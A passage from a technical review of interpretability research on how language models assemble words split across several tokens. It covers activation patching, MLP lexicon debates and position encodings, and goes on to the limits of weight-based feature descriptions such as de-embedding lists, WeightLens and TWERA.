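Kaplan and colleagues argue that in the second step, MLPs retrieve the word from an internal lexicon. They applied their lens to the vectors that the MLPs add to the residual stream for the misspelled words. For 70 percent of the words, an MLP in at least one layer added a vector whose closest embedding was that of the intended word (the paper's introduction gives 85 percent). This happened a few layers before the residual stream resembled the word.

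The team then deleted these additions. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that they had matched to the whole word using the lens, which affected about 5 percent of the layers. The share of words they could find in the residual stream with the lens fell from 85 to 18 percent. Deleting the same number of random MLP outputs changed little. The drop is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers removed the vectors that most resembled the word and then used the same lens to check whether the word was still there.

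A further experiment avoids this circularity by measuring the accuracy of the model's answers. The team asked for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. The model answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, 74 percent after random deletions, and 41 percent after the targeted ones. The MLP outputs that resemble a word therefore affect how well the model can use that word. The experiment doesn't show whether the MLPs look up the word's vector or compute it from the word's parts.

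### Pairs of split words

Busigin and Pinter designed their experiments to separate what attention contributes from what the MLP does. They judge success by canonicity, the similarity between a split word's vector and the vector of its single-token form. They measure it in the second-to-last layer, where it best predicts the model's behaviour. In Llama-2-7b, canonicity in that layer correlates at −0.86 with the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the split word and for the intact one. The correlation is weaker in the final layer, which reshapes the vectors for predicting the next token.

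The value depends heavily on how the word is split, as with the two versions of "advanced". For "shown", it is 0.96 when the tokens are "sh" and "own" but 0.29 when they are "show" and "n".

To find the cause of such differences, the researchers built thousands of pairs of splits that share one token, where one split succeeds and the other fails. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For example, they ran the model on "po" and "or", which it assembles well, and recorded the output of an attention layer at the second token. Next, they ran it on "err" and "or", which it assembles badly, replaced that layer's output at the second token with the recorded vector, and let the run finish. If the patched component carries the information needed to form "poor", the result should be closer to the model's vector for "poor".

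They report how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

When the researchers patched the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), the average similarity to the successful word's single-token vector rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits reached 0.91, so the patch closed $0.25/0.47$, or 53 percent, of the gap.

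| Shared token | Succeeds (canonicity) | Fails (canonicity) | Gap closed by layer-1 attention | Largest effect of one MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| first | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

When the pair shares its last token, the last position starts out the same in both runs, and only attention can bring in the difference. The 53 percent therefore shows that much of the information from the first fragment arrives through attention in layer 1. No other single component had as large an effect in these pairs, and patching earlier components had no effect.

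When the pair shares its first token, attention brings almost the same information in both runs. The average cosine similarity between the two attention outputs is 0.95, so patching the attention output closes only 1 percent of the gap. Attention therefore doesn't explain why "folder" succeeds where "food" fails, though "folder" may still need it. By contrast, patching the MLP output of layer 1 closes 53 percent of the gap.

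That second 53 percent is harder to interpret because "folder" and "food" have different last tokens. An MLP that encoded "lder" again, without combining it with "fo", might also push the result towards "folder". The pairs with the same last token give better evidence that MLPs combine the two sources. In those pairs, an MLP's output at the last position can differ between runs only because of information that attention has brought in, and patching the layer-2 MLP still closed 28 percent of the gap.

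The patches also changed the model's predictions. For failed splits that shared their last token with a successful one, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the successful partner's intact word 3.5 percent of the time before patching. Patching the attention output raised this to 27.6 percent, while patching in a vector from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9 percent. For the successful splits, the rate was 60.4 percent.

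Early attention also copies information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". The layer-1 attention patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for these phrases, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure. Attention in this layer therefore has about eight times as large an effect on the final vector when the tokens form a word.

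These results place assembly much earlier than the lens of Kaplan and colleagues, which works best in layer 15 of the same model. The two measurements are compatible because patching shows when the necessary information has arrived, which can be well before the vector resembles the finished word. After layer 2, the residual stream at the last fragment already carries enough information to close 80 percent of the gap, but only because the remaining layers continue to process it.

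### What the attention heads pass on

Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 account for most of this effect. Head 27 alone closes 17 percent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 close 7 percent as a pair. All three together close 39 percent, more than the 24 percent these effects add up to, so the heads seem to depend on one another. The effect comes mainly from the content they copy from the first token, since patching only where they attend makes almost no difference.

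The vectors that the three heads add do not yet represent the whole word, since they point only slightly towards the intact word's embedding. Their average cosine similarity to it is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, where 1 would be the same direction and 0 no relation. This small alignment still predicts success moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.52). Busigin and Pinter describe the heads' contribution as a nudge that the MLP uses together with the last fragment's embedding.

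Deleting the MLP output of layer 1 at the last fragment lowered canonicity for the successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. Deleting the MLP output of layer 0 lowered it by a similar amount, and deleting a single MLP output beyond layer 3 barely changed it. Even 0.78 is higher than the average of 0.65 for the worst fifth of split words. The layer-1 MLP is therefore important, but the other early layers can do much of the assembly without it.

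### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter extended the method to splits of up to six tokens, comparing words that differ only in the first token, such as "anticipation" and "participation", which can both end in "ic", "ipa" and "tion". With three tokens instead of two, the model needs about three more layers before the vector at the last position contains enough to close 80 percent of the gap. Each further token adds less than one layer. Six-token words reach this level by layer 6, within the first fifth of the network.

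The distance between the differing token and the last token also matters. Three-token words that differ in the middle token reach the same level by layer 3, compared with layer 5 for those that differ in the first token.

The intermediate tokens help pass information from the first token along the word. To test this, the researchers took successful splits and replaced the vectors at intermediate positions with those from failed ones. The tokens at these positions were the same in both words, so any harm had to come from changing the information they had picked up from the first token. In words of three to five tokens, each position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step along the word. Information therefore seems to move from one position to the next through successive layers.

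No single relay is essential. Replacing all the intermediate vectors in five-token words lowered canonicity by up to 21 percent, 1.6 times the sum of the effects of replacing each one alone. Other positions can evidently partly compensate for a damaged one.

### Differences between models

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models the team tested, but their depth varied with how each model represents the order of tokens. Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from those scores that grows with distance. In older models such as GPT-2, each position has its own learned vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding. Attention then has to compute the distance between two tokens from their position vectors.

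| Position encoding | Models | Layer reached for 2 tokens | Layer reached for 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama-2-7b, Gemma-2-2B, GPT-J-6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo-1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 11–17 |

The table lists the first layers at which the vector at the last position contains enough information to close 80 percent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token immediately, while a model with learned positions needs several layers to do so. They have not tested this explanation, and twelve models are a small sample, but the other differences between the models do not split them into the same groups. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same training data and tokenizer, but GPT-J reaches the threshold for two-token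 words in layer 1 and GPT-Neo in layer 5. They also differ in size, but size has no consistent effect across the twelve models.

A sparse feature can respond only to information that has already reached its layer. In a rotary model, a feature in layer 3 may receive assembled two-token words. In GPT-2 XL, two-token words reach the threshold only in layer 7, and four-token words only in layer 17 of 48. The surname and citation features described earlier come from GPT-2 small, which was not among the twelve models but, like GPT-2 XL, uses learned positions.

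Early on, the model's vectors indicate whether assembly will succeed. The researchers computed a single direction by subtracting the average vector of failed splits at the critical layer from the average for successful ones. In Llama-2-7b, a randomly chosen successful split lies further along this direction than a randomly chosen failed one 94 percent of the time. A direction computed from isolated words still achieved 91 percent on different words in natural sentences. The researchers left out the middle 60 percent of the words, which made the task easier than it would be on ordinary text. The results still show that one fixed direction can carry information about a combination of tokens, regardless of which word they form.

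### Retrieval or composition

Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP looks words up. For their main argument, they multiplied the layer-1 MLP output at the last fragment by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, then declined, with no step or plateau. In their view, this rules out discrete key-value retrieval, in which the MLP would recognize a combination of fragments as a key and return the vector stored with it.

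The inference is weak because the scaling takes place after the MLP has produced its output, $\mathbf{v}$. The experiment adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream, and the later layers turn a gradual change in their input into a gradual change in canonicity. They would do so whether the MLP had computed $\mathbf{v}$ from the fragments or copied it from a table. A sudden jump would have suggested that the later layers need a nearly complete word before they respond, but its absence is little evidence about where $\mathbf{v}$ came from. Averaging across words could also hide jumps that occur at different values of $\alpha$ for different words.

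A more direct test would replace part of the MLP's input, the attention signal from "err", with the signal from "po" in small steps. If the MLP looks up the word, its output should stay nearly unchanged for a while and then switch quickly to another word, whereas if it blends the fragments, its output should change throughout.

The experiment also does not test what Kaplan and colleagues claim. They describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the same word in more than one layer, and they explicitly contrast it with a key-value dictionary. One would expect a soft lexicon to respond gradually.

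In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the vector for a whole word resembles the sum of the vectors for its parts. They chose 3,432 words that are single tokens in the vocabulary but can also be spelled with two other tokens, as "limit" can with "li" and "mit". They fed the word and each piece to the model separately, added the vectors of the pieces, and applied a rotation learned from other words to the sum. They then checked whether the closest whole-word vector was the vector for the original word.

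Simple addition worked well at nearly all depths in Gemma 2 and Aya-expanse, and until the late layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the embeddings and hardly at all in the layers above. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama models either combine the pieces in a more complicated way or memorize the words. When they fed both pieces to the model together, the sum matched much better in the middle layers of the Llama models. This improvement doesn't show how the models assemble words, because the vector at the second piece may already represent the whole word, however the model produced it.

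In every model, addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" or "hotpot", than for words without them, such as "dog". A model can derive more of a word like "prepared" from general patterns. The pieces of a word like "dog" offer few clues to its meaning, so the model must have stored something about the whole word.

The model must therefore store some information about words, but it is unlikely to have a separate entry for every token sequence. It can assemble "poor" from "po" and "or", even though the tokenizer would not normally split the word that way and training gave the model little reason to learn an entry for that pair. Both facts are consistent with the model storing its knowledge of a word in weights it also uses for many other words, and retrieving that knowledge from different combinations of fragments. Neither team's experiments rule this out. If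 it is correct, the MLP weights contain no list of words that researchers could read out.

### Structure for joining fragments in fixed weights

Most of this evidence comes from activations. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda and colleagues examined the attention step without running the model. They worked on the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the input at each position is just the token's embedding $\mathbf{e}$ plus the position's vector $\mathbf{p}$. The score that determines how strongly a head at position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$ is then

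$$s_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{e}_i + \mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{W}_{QK}\,(\mathbf{e}_j + \mathbf{p}_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{\mathbf{b}\,(\mathbf{e}_j + \mathbf{p}_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{QK}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are fixed weights of the head. Each $\sigma$ comes from the model's rescaling of its input and depends only on the token and its position. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, which separate the effects of the tokens from those of their positions.

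The term $\mathbf{e}_i\mathbf{W}_{QK}\mathbf{e}_j^\top$, divided by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, measures the affinity between two tokens. Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" and "Al" scored highest, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens" with "iens". For "Jackson", "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" scored highest in the same head, and for "tarian", "Liber" scored highest in head 4.

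To go beyond examples, the team compared the scores with how often pairs of tokens are adjacent in a large collection of web text. On their measure, 1 means that the scores rank pairs from the text above all others, and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 had a value of 0.88, and heads 11 and 6 had values of about 0.8. Head 1 had only 0.40 because it gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which do not help join "sap" to "iens". Many frequent pairs, such as "of the", are not units, so a high value shows that a head links tokens that often occur together, but is only indirect evidence that it assembles words.

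One positional term grows roughly linearly towards the current position and another oscillates, and their sum concentrates attention on the last few tokens. The attention the team measured on real text closely matched this prediction for head 7, but not for head 1, where the affinity between identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

Affinity and closeness together explain how a head can attend from "iens" to "sap" in the layer that Lad and colleagues treated as depending on the current token alone. They don't explain how a head would join "iens" to the preceding token but keep a complete word such as "green" separate. Kamoda and colleagues leave the question of how and where GPT-2 makes this switch to future work. Their analysis also covers only where the heads attend, not what they copy or how the MLP uses it. The formula doesn't apply beyond the first layer, because the input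 to attention there depends on all the preceding text.

Kamoda and colleagues suggest that in a 12-layer model, the first layer may already contain the main mechanism. The patching results give some reason to doubt this. In GPT-2 Large and XL, the last fragment's vector after layer 1 closes only 2.3 percent of the gap, compared with 60.5 percent in Llama-2-7b. GPT-2 small might differ from the larger versions, but finding the right earlier token in the first layer is at most the start of assembling the word.

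### Words without a token of their own

Busigin and Pinter give the most detailed account of assembly, but they studied words that don't need to be assembled, because canonicity requires a single-token form. Kaplan and colleagues' lens results and deletions of MLP outputs have the same restriction. Yang and colleagues also checked for tokens that exist in the vocabulary.

Naturally split words such as "northeastern" may work differently. The tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" appeared in that order whenever Llama-2-7b's training text contained the word in that form, so the model had ample opportunity to learn the sequence. It had almost no opportunity to learn an artificial split such as "po" and "or". If models do store some token sequences as entries, those entries are most likely to be for naturally split words, which the experiments against retrieval left out.

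For naturally split words, the repetition test shows that a single vector often represents the whole word, and the attention measurements show that the last token attends strongly to the earlier fragments in the same early layers. None of these experiments tests what the MLPs contribute for these words. Busigin and Pinter note that testing this would require a different point of comparison, or a way of judging success from the model's behaviour alone.

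## Why the input-side list misses assembled words

A de-embedding list ranks tokens by how much each contributes to a feature as the current token. At the end of "Neil Young" or "northeastern", the current token is only "Young" or "astern", and information about the earlier tokens reaches the feature by routes the list leaves out. Depending on the route, the list's description of the feature can be incomplete, misleading or pure noise.

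### Where a feature's input comes from

Take a feature in layer $l'$ and the last-fragment position $t$ of some unit. Since the residual stream is a sum, the feature's input is one too. The derivation in Dunefsky and colleagues divides it by source:

$$\underbrace{\mathbf{f}_{enc}\cdot\mathbf{e}_t}_{\text{current token}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\sum_{s\le t} A^{(h)}_{ts}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\mathbf{OV}}^{(h)\,T}\,\mathbf{f}_{enc}\right)\cdot\mathbf{x}_{pre}^{(s)}}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i} z_i\left(\mathbf{f}_{dec}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{f}_{enc}\right)}_{\text{earlier features}} + b$$

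The first term is the product of the encoder vector with the current token's embedding. The second sums over every attention head $h$ up to layer $l'$ and every position $s$ up to $t$, where $A^{(h)}_{ts}$ is how strongly the head attends from $t$ to $s$, and $\mathbf{x}_{pre}^{(s)}$ is the residual stream it reads at $s$. The third sums over the features of earlier layers at position $t$, each weighted by its activation $z_i$. The constant $b$ consists of the feature's bias and other fixed contributions, including, in GPT-2, that of the learned position vector. The feature's activation is the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

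The de-embedding $\mathbf{W_E}^T\mathbf{f}_{enc}$ gives only the value of the first term, for every token that could appear at position $t$. It leaves out the attention and earlier-feature terms, which depend on the text. It also leaves out the bias, but the bias adds the same constant for every token, so it can't change their ranking.

The third term is only as accurate as the transcoders' approximations of the MLPs, which can lose information about context. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the MLPs before the "caught" feature with transcoders, the feature's activation was 16.45 for "He was caught" and 9.00 for "He caught the ball", a much smaller difference than in the original model.

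How much a de-embedding list omits depends on the layer and the architecture. In the Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. The list for a first-layer feature in Pythia therefore covers everything except the bias and the rescaling of the input. In GPT-2, the first MLP comes after the first attention layer, so its features can respond to earlier fragments. From the second layer on, features in both kinds of model can receive input from earlier tokens and earlier features.

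### Entries for last fragments only

Suppose one feature activates only on "social security" and another only on "national security". Where each activates, the current token is "security", and both features may have this token at the top of their lists. The words "social" and "national" contribute through the attention term, after the head's matrix $\mathbf{W_{OV}}$ has transformed them. But their scores in the de-embedding list measure only how strongly each word would contribute to the feature's activation if it were the current token. The two features could therefore have identical lists even though they never activate on the same phrase.

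Researchers can also score the earlier tokens from fixed weights. For a single head, the product of $\mathbf{W_{OV}}^T\mathbf{f}_{enc}$ with every embedding ranks tokens by how much they would increase the feature's activation if the head copied from them. This is close to what Dunefsky and colleagues did for the "greater than" task, where they already knew which head to use. When the head isn't known, a layer-8 feature in GPT-2 small has 108 such lists, one for each head in the first nine layers, and these cover only the routes that pass through one head and no MLP. The weights also don't determine whether the head attends to the earlier fragment.

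### Both fragments or either one

Even correct lists for each fragment don't show how the fragments combine. Consider an invented feature for "Neil Young" with a bias of −1.0. The current token "Young" contributes 0.6, and an attention head that copies from the previous position contributes another 0.6 if it finds "Neil" there. The feature fires only when both contributions are present. A second feature with the same encoder vector but a bias of −0.5 has the same lists, yet it fires when either contribution is present.

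| Text | From current token | From previous token | Activation with bias −1.0 | Activation with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Young | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| another first name + Young | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Neil + another surname | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first feature requires both names, while either is enough for the second. Yet "Young" has the same score in both features' de-embedding lists, and "Neil" has the same score in both features' lists for the head, because the calculation doesn't use the bias. Someone who sees "Young" in one of a feature's lists and "Neil" in the other would naturally conclude that either token activates the feature, which is wrong for the first feature.

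In this small example, comparing the score with the bias solves the problem. Since $0.6 - 1.0$ is negative, "Young" alone can't activate the first feature. The comparison is less reliable in a real model because other heads and earlier features also contribute, and the head may divide its attention. If only half of its attention goes to "Neil", that name contributes 0.3, the total after the bias falls to −0.1, and the feature stays off even for the complete name.

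Adding up separate contributions also limits what a feature can detect in one step. Suppose a feature activates on both "social security" and "prime factors", with each of the four words contributing 0.6 in its place and a bias of −1.0. It also activates just as strongly on "social factors" and "prime security". If the attention stays the same, changing the four contributions can remove one of these false matches but not both, because the inputs for the two mixed phrases have the same total as the inputs for the two real ones, so at least one must be positive if both real phrases have positive inputs. An earlier MLP must combine the fragments before a feature can respond to several unrelated units and not to their mixtures.

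### When the list is noise

Once an early MLP has combined a word's fragments, a later feature can respond to the whole word. The later feature's encoder vector then points along the decoder vectors of the earlier features that represent the word, and nearly all of the feature's input comes from the third term of the sum. The encoder vector doesn't have to align with any token's embedding. Its dot products with the embeddings may all be small and coincidental, but sorting them still produces a highest-scoring token and a list that looks normal.

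Golimblevskaia and colleagues found such a list in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, for a feature that activates on variants of the word "all". The highest-scoring tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activated the feature when the researchers fed them to the model. All three are the last words of names (Phnom Penh, Charles de Gaulle, Kaiser Permanente). A reader who knew that these lists contain only final fragments might easily have thought the feature detects names.

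An analysis of the prompt "The team completed all" explained the layer-20 feature better than its token list did. The embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 to the feature, and a layer-18 feature contributed 8.03. The layer-18 feature has a sensible list, with "All", "all" and "ALL" near the top, and the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to it. The layer-20 feature therefore depends heavily on a feature that already detects the word. The embedding can contribute 8.91 despite the poor list because this analysis also counts routes through attention heads, which a de-embedding leaves out.

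The word in this example is a single token, so the researchers could recover a correct label by going back one feature. If the layer-18 feature had recognized "northeastern", its own list could at best have contained "astern".

The useful information can also be at the bottom of a list. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a feature that activates strongly only on line breaks inside repeated declarations in computer code. The line-break token has a weak positive weight to the feature, and many other tokens have larger weights. The strongest negative weights belong to other whitespace tokens. Attention brings in similar evidence of code at line breaks and at these other tokens, where the negative direct weights suppress the feature. A feature for a multi-token name could work similarly: the earlier fragments would activate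 it through attention, and the direct weights would rule out wrong endings. The correct ending would then be somewhere in the middle of the list.

### The surname feature again

The feature for surname endings such as "kowski" belongs to the first MLP of GPT-2 small. There is no earlier MLP, so the third term of its input is empty. The list is unlikely to be noise, since the endings at the top have so much in common. But it doesn't show how much the first attention layer contributes, or whether an ending can overcome the bias on its own.

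To test whether a feature labeled "Polish surnames" responds to more than the ending "kowski", one can collect surnames with that ending, record the feature's activation at the final token, and then replace the earlier fragments with the beginnings of ordinary words, keeping the ending in place. If the activation hardly changes, the feature responds to the ending alone and the label is too broad. If the activation disappears, the feature depends on the earlier fragments. Swapping in the beginnings of other Polish surnames would then show whether it responds to surnames in general or only to particular ones. A first-layer feature can only add up the contributions of its fragments, so it would probably also activate on mixtures of surnames, but a mixture of two Polish surnames usually looks like another Polish surname.

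Attribution can supplement this test. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each input token on each active feature, which would give separate numbers for "kowski" and for the fragments before it. These numbers apply to one text with its attention pattern held fixed, so the researcher would still have to replace the fragments to see what happens without them.

In the blind case study of the citation feature, Dunefsky and colleagues inferred from a layer-6 feature at position 35 of the hidden text that the token there was probably a surname or part of one. The text turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969;", with the year at position 36 and the semicolon at 37, so the token at position 35 must have been the comma. First-layer features for "P" and "ck" had contributed from positions 32 and 34. The lists correctly pointed to a surname, but attention had carried the information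 from its fragments to a later token.

### How many features depend on context

In their blind comparison on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues marked only 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features as context-free, meaning that the feature seemed to fire on a single token "(or two tokens)" whatever the surrounding text. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from 7 to 28 percent. They marked 16 of the 38 interpretable sparse autoencoder features as context-free, so the share also depends on whether the features come from a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder.

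The team picked layer 15 because it expected complex features there. A sample from the first layer, where features tend to respond to single tokens, would probably have given a much higher count. The team studied nine randomly chosen features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small in detail. Only one, for the word "All", was a plain single-token feature.

Many kinds of features depend on context, so the other 35 features in the Pythia sample need not represent multi-token units. One of the 35 responds to phrases about short amounts of time, which have no fixed wording. The "caught" feature depends on grammar, and others may depend on the topic or language of a passage. The 35 may also leave out some features that do represent multi-token units, because under the wording "(or two tokens)" a feature for a fixed two-token name might count as context-free.

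A feature can also be context-free and respond to a fragment. The team gives the example of a feature for "oc" in the middle of words, which activates on both "unequivocally" and "Advocates", so the fragment is the right description.

Neither Dunefsky and colleagues nor Golimblevskaia and colleagues report multi-token features separately from other context-dependent features, so their counts don't show how many features the first two problems affect. To separate the two groups, one would have to keep the tokens of a candidate unit and change everything before them. A feature for the unit should stay active after this change, while a feature that depends on the topic or the sentence's grammar should often become inactive.

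### WeightLens

WeightLens, an automatic method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, is meant to remove the noise from these lists. It works through the model from the first layer to the last, so each feature can inherit candidate tokens from the descriptions of earlier features. The outlier threshold for tokens is 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the threshold for connections to earlier features is 3. A validation step then tests each candidate token without any context. Finally, WeightLens merges different forms of the same word. Users can add outliers from the logit list, but the method cannot check them.

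The outlier threshold alone would let some noise through, because if a GPT-2 feature's scores were random and normally distributed, one or two of the 50,257 tokens would be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. Candidates from earlier features address the problem of the "all" feature, which can take over the correct tokens from layer 18. Validation removes accidental matches. For example, one of the strongest connections to a layer-21 feature that activates on insects living in plants came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages, and validation filtered out that second feature's tokens.

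For multi-token units, however, the validation step discards correct evidence. In the invented example, "Young" alone scores $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$, so WeightLens would reject it. This avoids wrongly implying that "Young" is enough to activate the feature, but it leaves no input tokens to describe the feature. The unit can't be passed on to later features either, because only validated single tokens pass from one layer to the next.

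Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a comparable loss in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature activates on plotting commands in Python code, and a strongly connected feature in layer 2 activates on "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activated the layer-3 feature by itself, so both failed validation. The token "receptor" does activate the feature, so it passed. The description was accurate but incomplete, because it omitted the plotting commands.

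WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, the team evaluated the descriptions of about 250 features per layer for clarity and purity, with the help of a language model. Clarity is high if texts written to match the description activate the feature much more strongly than ordinary text does. Purity is high if the feature activates mainly on text that matches the description. The team compared WeightLens with two sets of descriptions based on activations, one from the website Neuronpedia and the other from MaxAct*, a method that shows a language model 15 passages on which the feature is strongly active.

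| Layer | Clarity, WeightLens | Clarity, MaxAct* | Purity, WeightLens | Purity, MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

In all ten layers with reported scores, WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity than both alternatives. This means that its tokens do activate the feature, but the feature also activates on text they don't cover. That text could include multi-token units, along with every other kind of context.

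Purity was lowest in layer 10. In layer 12, an average of only six features are active on each token, but few of the layer's features respond to particular tokens. Most are extremely dependent on context, and the team calls this the least interpretable layer from weights alone. The purity averages don't reflect this because they include only features for which WeightLens found a description. The few layer 12 features with validated tokens had a purity of 0.55, higher than in the first layer.

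Token-based features become more common again in later layers, where many connect a token with a likely continuation, such as "apologize" with "for". Llama also has fewer token-based features in the middle layers, but GPT-2 does not. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that Llama's and Gemma's features are harder to read from weights because both models use rotary position encoding. Early word assembly might also contribute. In the patching experiments on split words, models with rotary encoding assembled words within the first few layers, so their middle-layer features can respond to whole words that no single token matches.

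Descriptions from activations were also poor for features without validated tokens. Many of these features are therefore hard to describe by any current method, and access to text alone doesn't solve the problem. CircuitLens, the companion method for context-dependent features, uses text to find the earlier tokens that contribute to an activation.

### Interference between fixed weights

The noise in de-embedding lists is one case of a general problem with reading fixed weights. GPT-2 small has 50,257 token embeddings and 24,576 transcoder features per layer, and these share a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. Their vectors can't all be at right angles, so almost every pair has a nonzero dot product, including pairs that never occur together in real text. Researchers call such a connection interference if it has no useful effect on the model's behaviour.

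Turner and colleagues demonstrated this in a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, small enough for them to measure how individual connections affect its predictions. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", as if the two could form a word. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the connection only makes predictions worse. This example concerns an output score, but connections from tokens to features come from the same kind of product.

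Useful and harmful connections occurred at every size in their model, which conflicts with WeightLens's assumption that only unusually large connections are meaningful. For example, the weight from the line-break token to the line-break feature is much too small to count as an outlier. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. In the same model, the strongest outputs of a feature for Chinese text helped predict Chinese characters.

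The main proposed remedy uses data to reweight the connections. The Anthropic researchers who developed the cross-layer transcoder call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For an earlier feature $i$ and a later feature $j$ with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\left(\mathbf{f}_{dec}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{f}_{enc}^{(j)}\right)$$

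where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, with more weight on the places where the later one is strongly active. Suppose that two earlier features have fixed weights of 3 and 1 to the same later feature. If the first is never active at the same time as the later feature, its TWERA is 0. If the second has a weighted average activation of 2, its TWERA is 2, and it moves to the top.

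TWERA can't be computed from the weights alone because it requires running the model on text. Inputs missing from that text have no influence on the averages, which defeats one of the main reasons for using fixed weights in safety research. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also point out that TWERA often differs substantially from the original weights, so a different body of text could give different results. A tiny fixed weight can become one of the largest if the two features are often active together. Conversely, if one feature reliably keeps another from activating, the two are never active together, and TWERA reduces a real and important inhibitory connection to zero.

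Reweighting can't make a model's connections sparse enough to read one by one, either. Turner and colleagues used a related but more direct measure that estimates how much each connection changes the model's output. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of roughly 3.3 at the end of training. That still left about 100 million connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

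For a de-embedding list, the same formula would multiply each token's score by the share of the feature's total activation that occurs on that token. "Penh" would drop out of the list for the "all" feature, and the line-break token would rise to the top of the list for its own feature. Only "Young" would remain in the list for the "Neil Young" feature, with nothing to indicate that "Neil" has to come first. TWERA covers only the direct connections at a single position and leaves out attention, through which the earlier fragments reach the feature.

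## Why the output-side list shows only fragments

A de-embedding list can contain only the end of "Neil Young". The logit list has the opposite problem. It scores only the next token, so when a model is about to write the name, the list can capture "Neil" but not the "Young" that follows.

### What the logit list measures

The logit list covers only a feature's direct effect, $\mathbf{W_U}\mathbf{f}_{dec}$. To compare this with the full effect, suppose that the feature is in layer $l$ and active at position $t$. Let $\mathbf{x}_{final}^{(t')}$ be the residual stream after the last layer at some position $t' \ge t$. Leaving aside the rescaling before the unembedding, a small increase in the feature's activation changes the output scores at $t'$, per unit, by approximately

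$$\mathbf{W_U}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_{final}^{(t')}}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{(l,t)}}\,\mathbf{f}_{dec}$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It contains the rate at which each number in the final vector changes with each number in the earlier one.

The residual stream carries the feature's vector forward, so the Jacobian at the feature's own position $t$ is the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ plus the effects of later layers. Later positions have no identity term, because each position has its own residual stream and only attention moves information between them. The logit list keeps only the identity term at position $t$.

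### Phrases that begin with the same token

Suppose one feature leads a model to write "black hole" and another leads it to write "black coffee". The next token is "black" in both cases, so it may top both features' logit lists, as well as the list of a feature for the colour. Entries further down can help a reader guess the difference, for example if the first feature also promotes "galaxy" and the second "espresso". But a feature that promotes one phrase and nothing related to it gives the reader no such clues.

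When the tokenizer splits a word, the first token can be even less informative. In Llama-2-7b, a feature that makes the model start the word "northeastern" directly raises the score of "n", which also begins many other words.

### Continuations from inside a word

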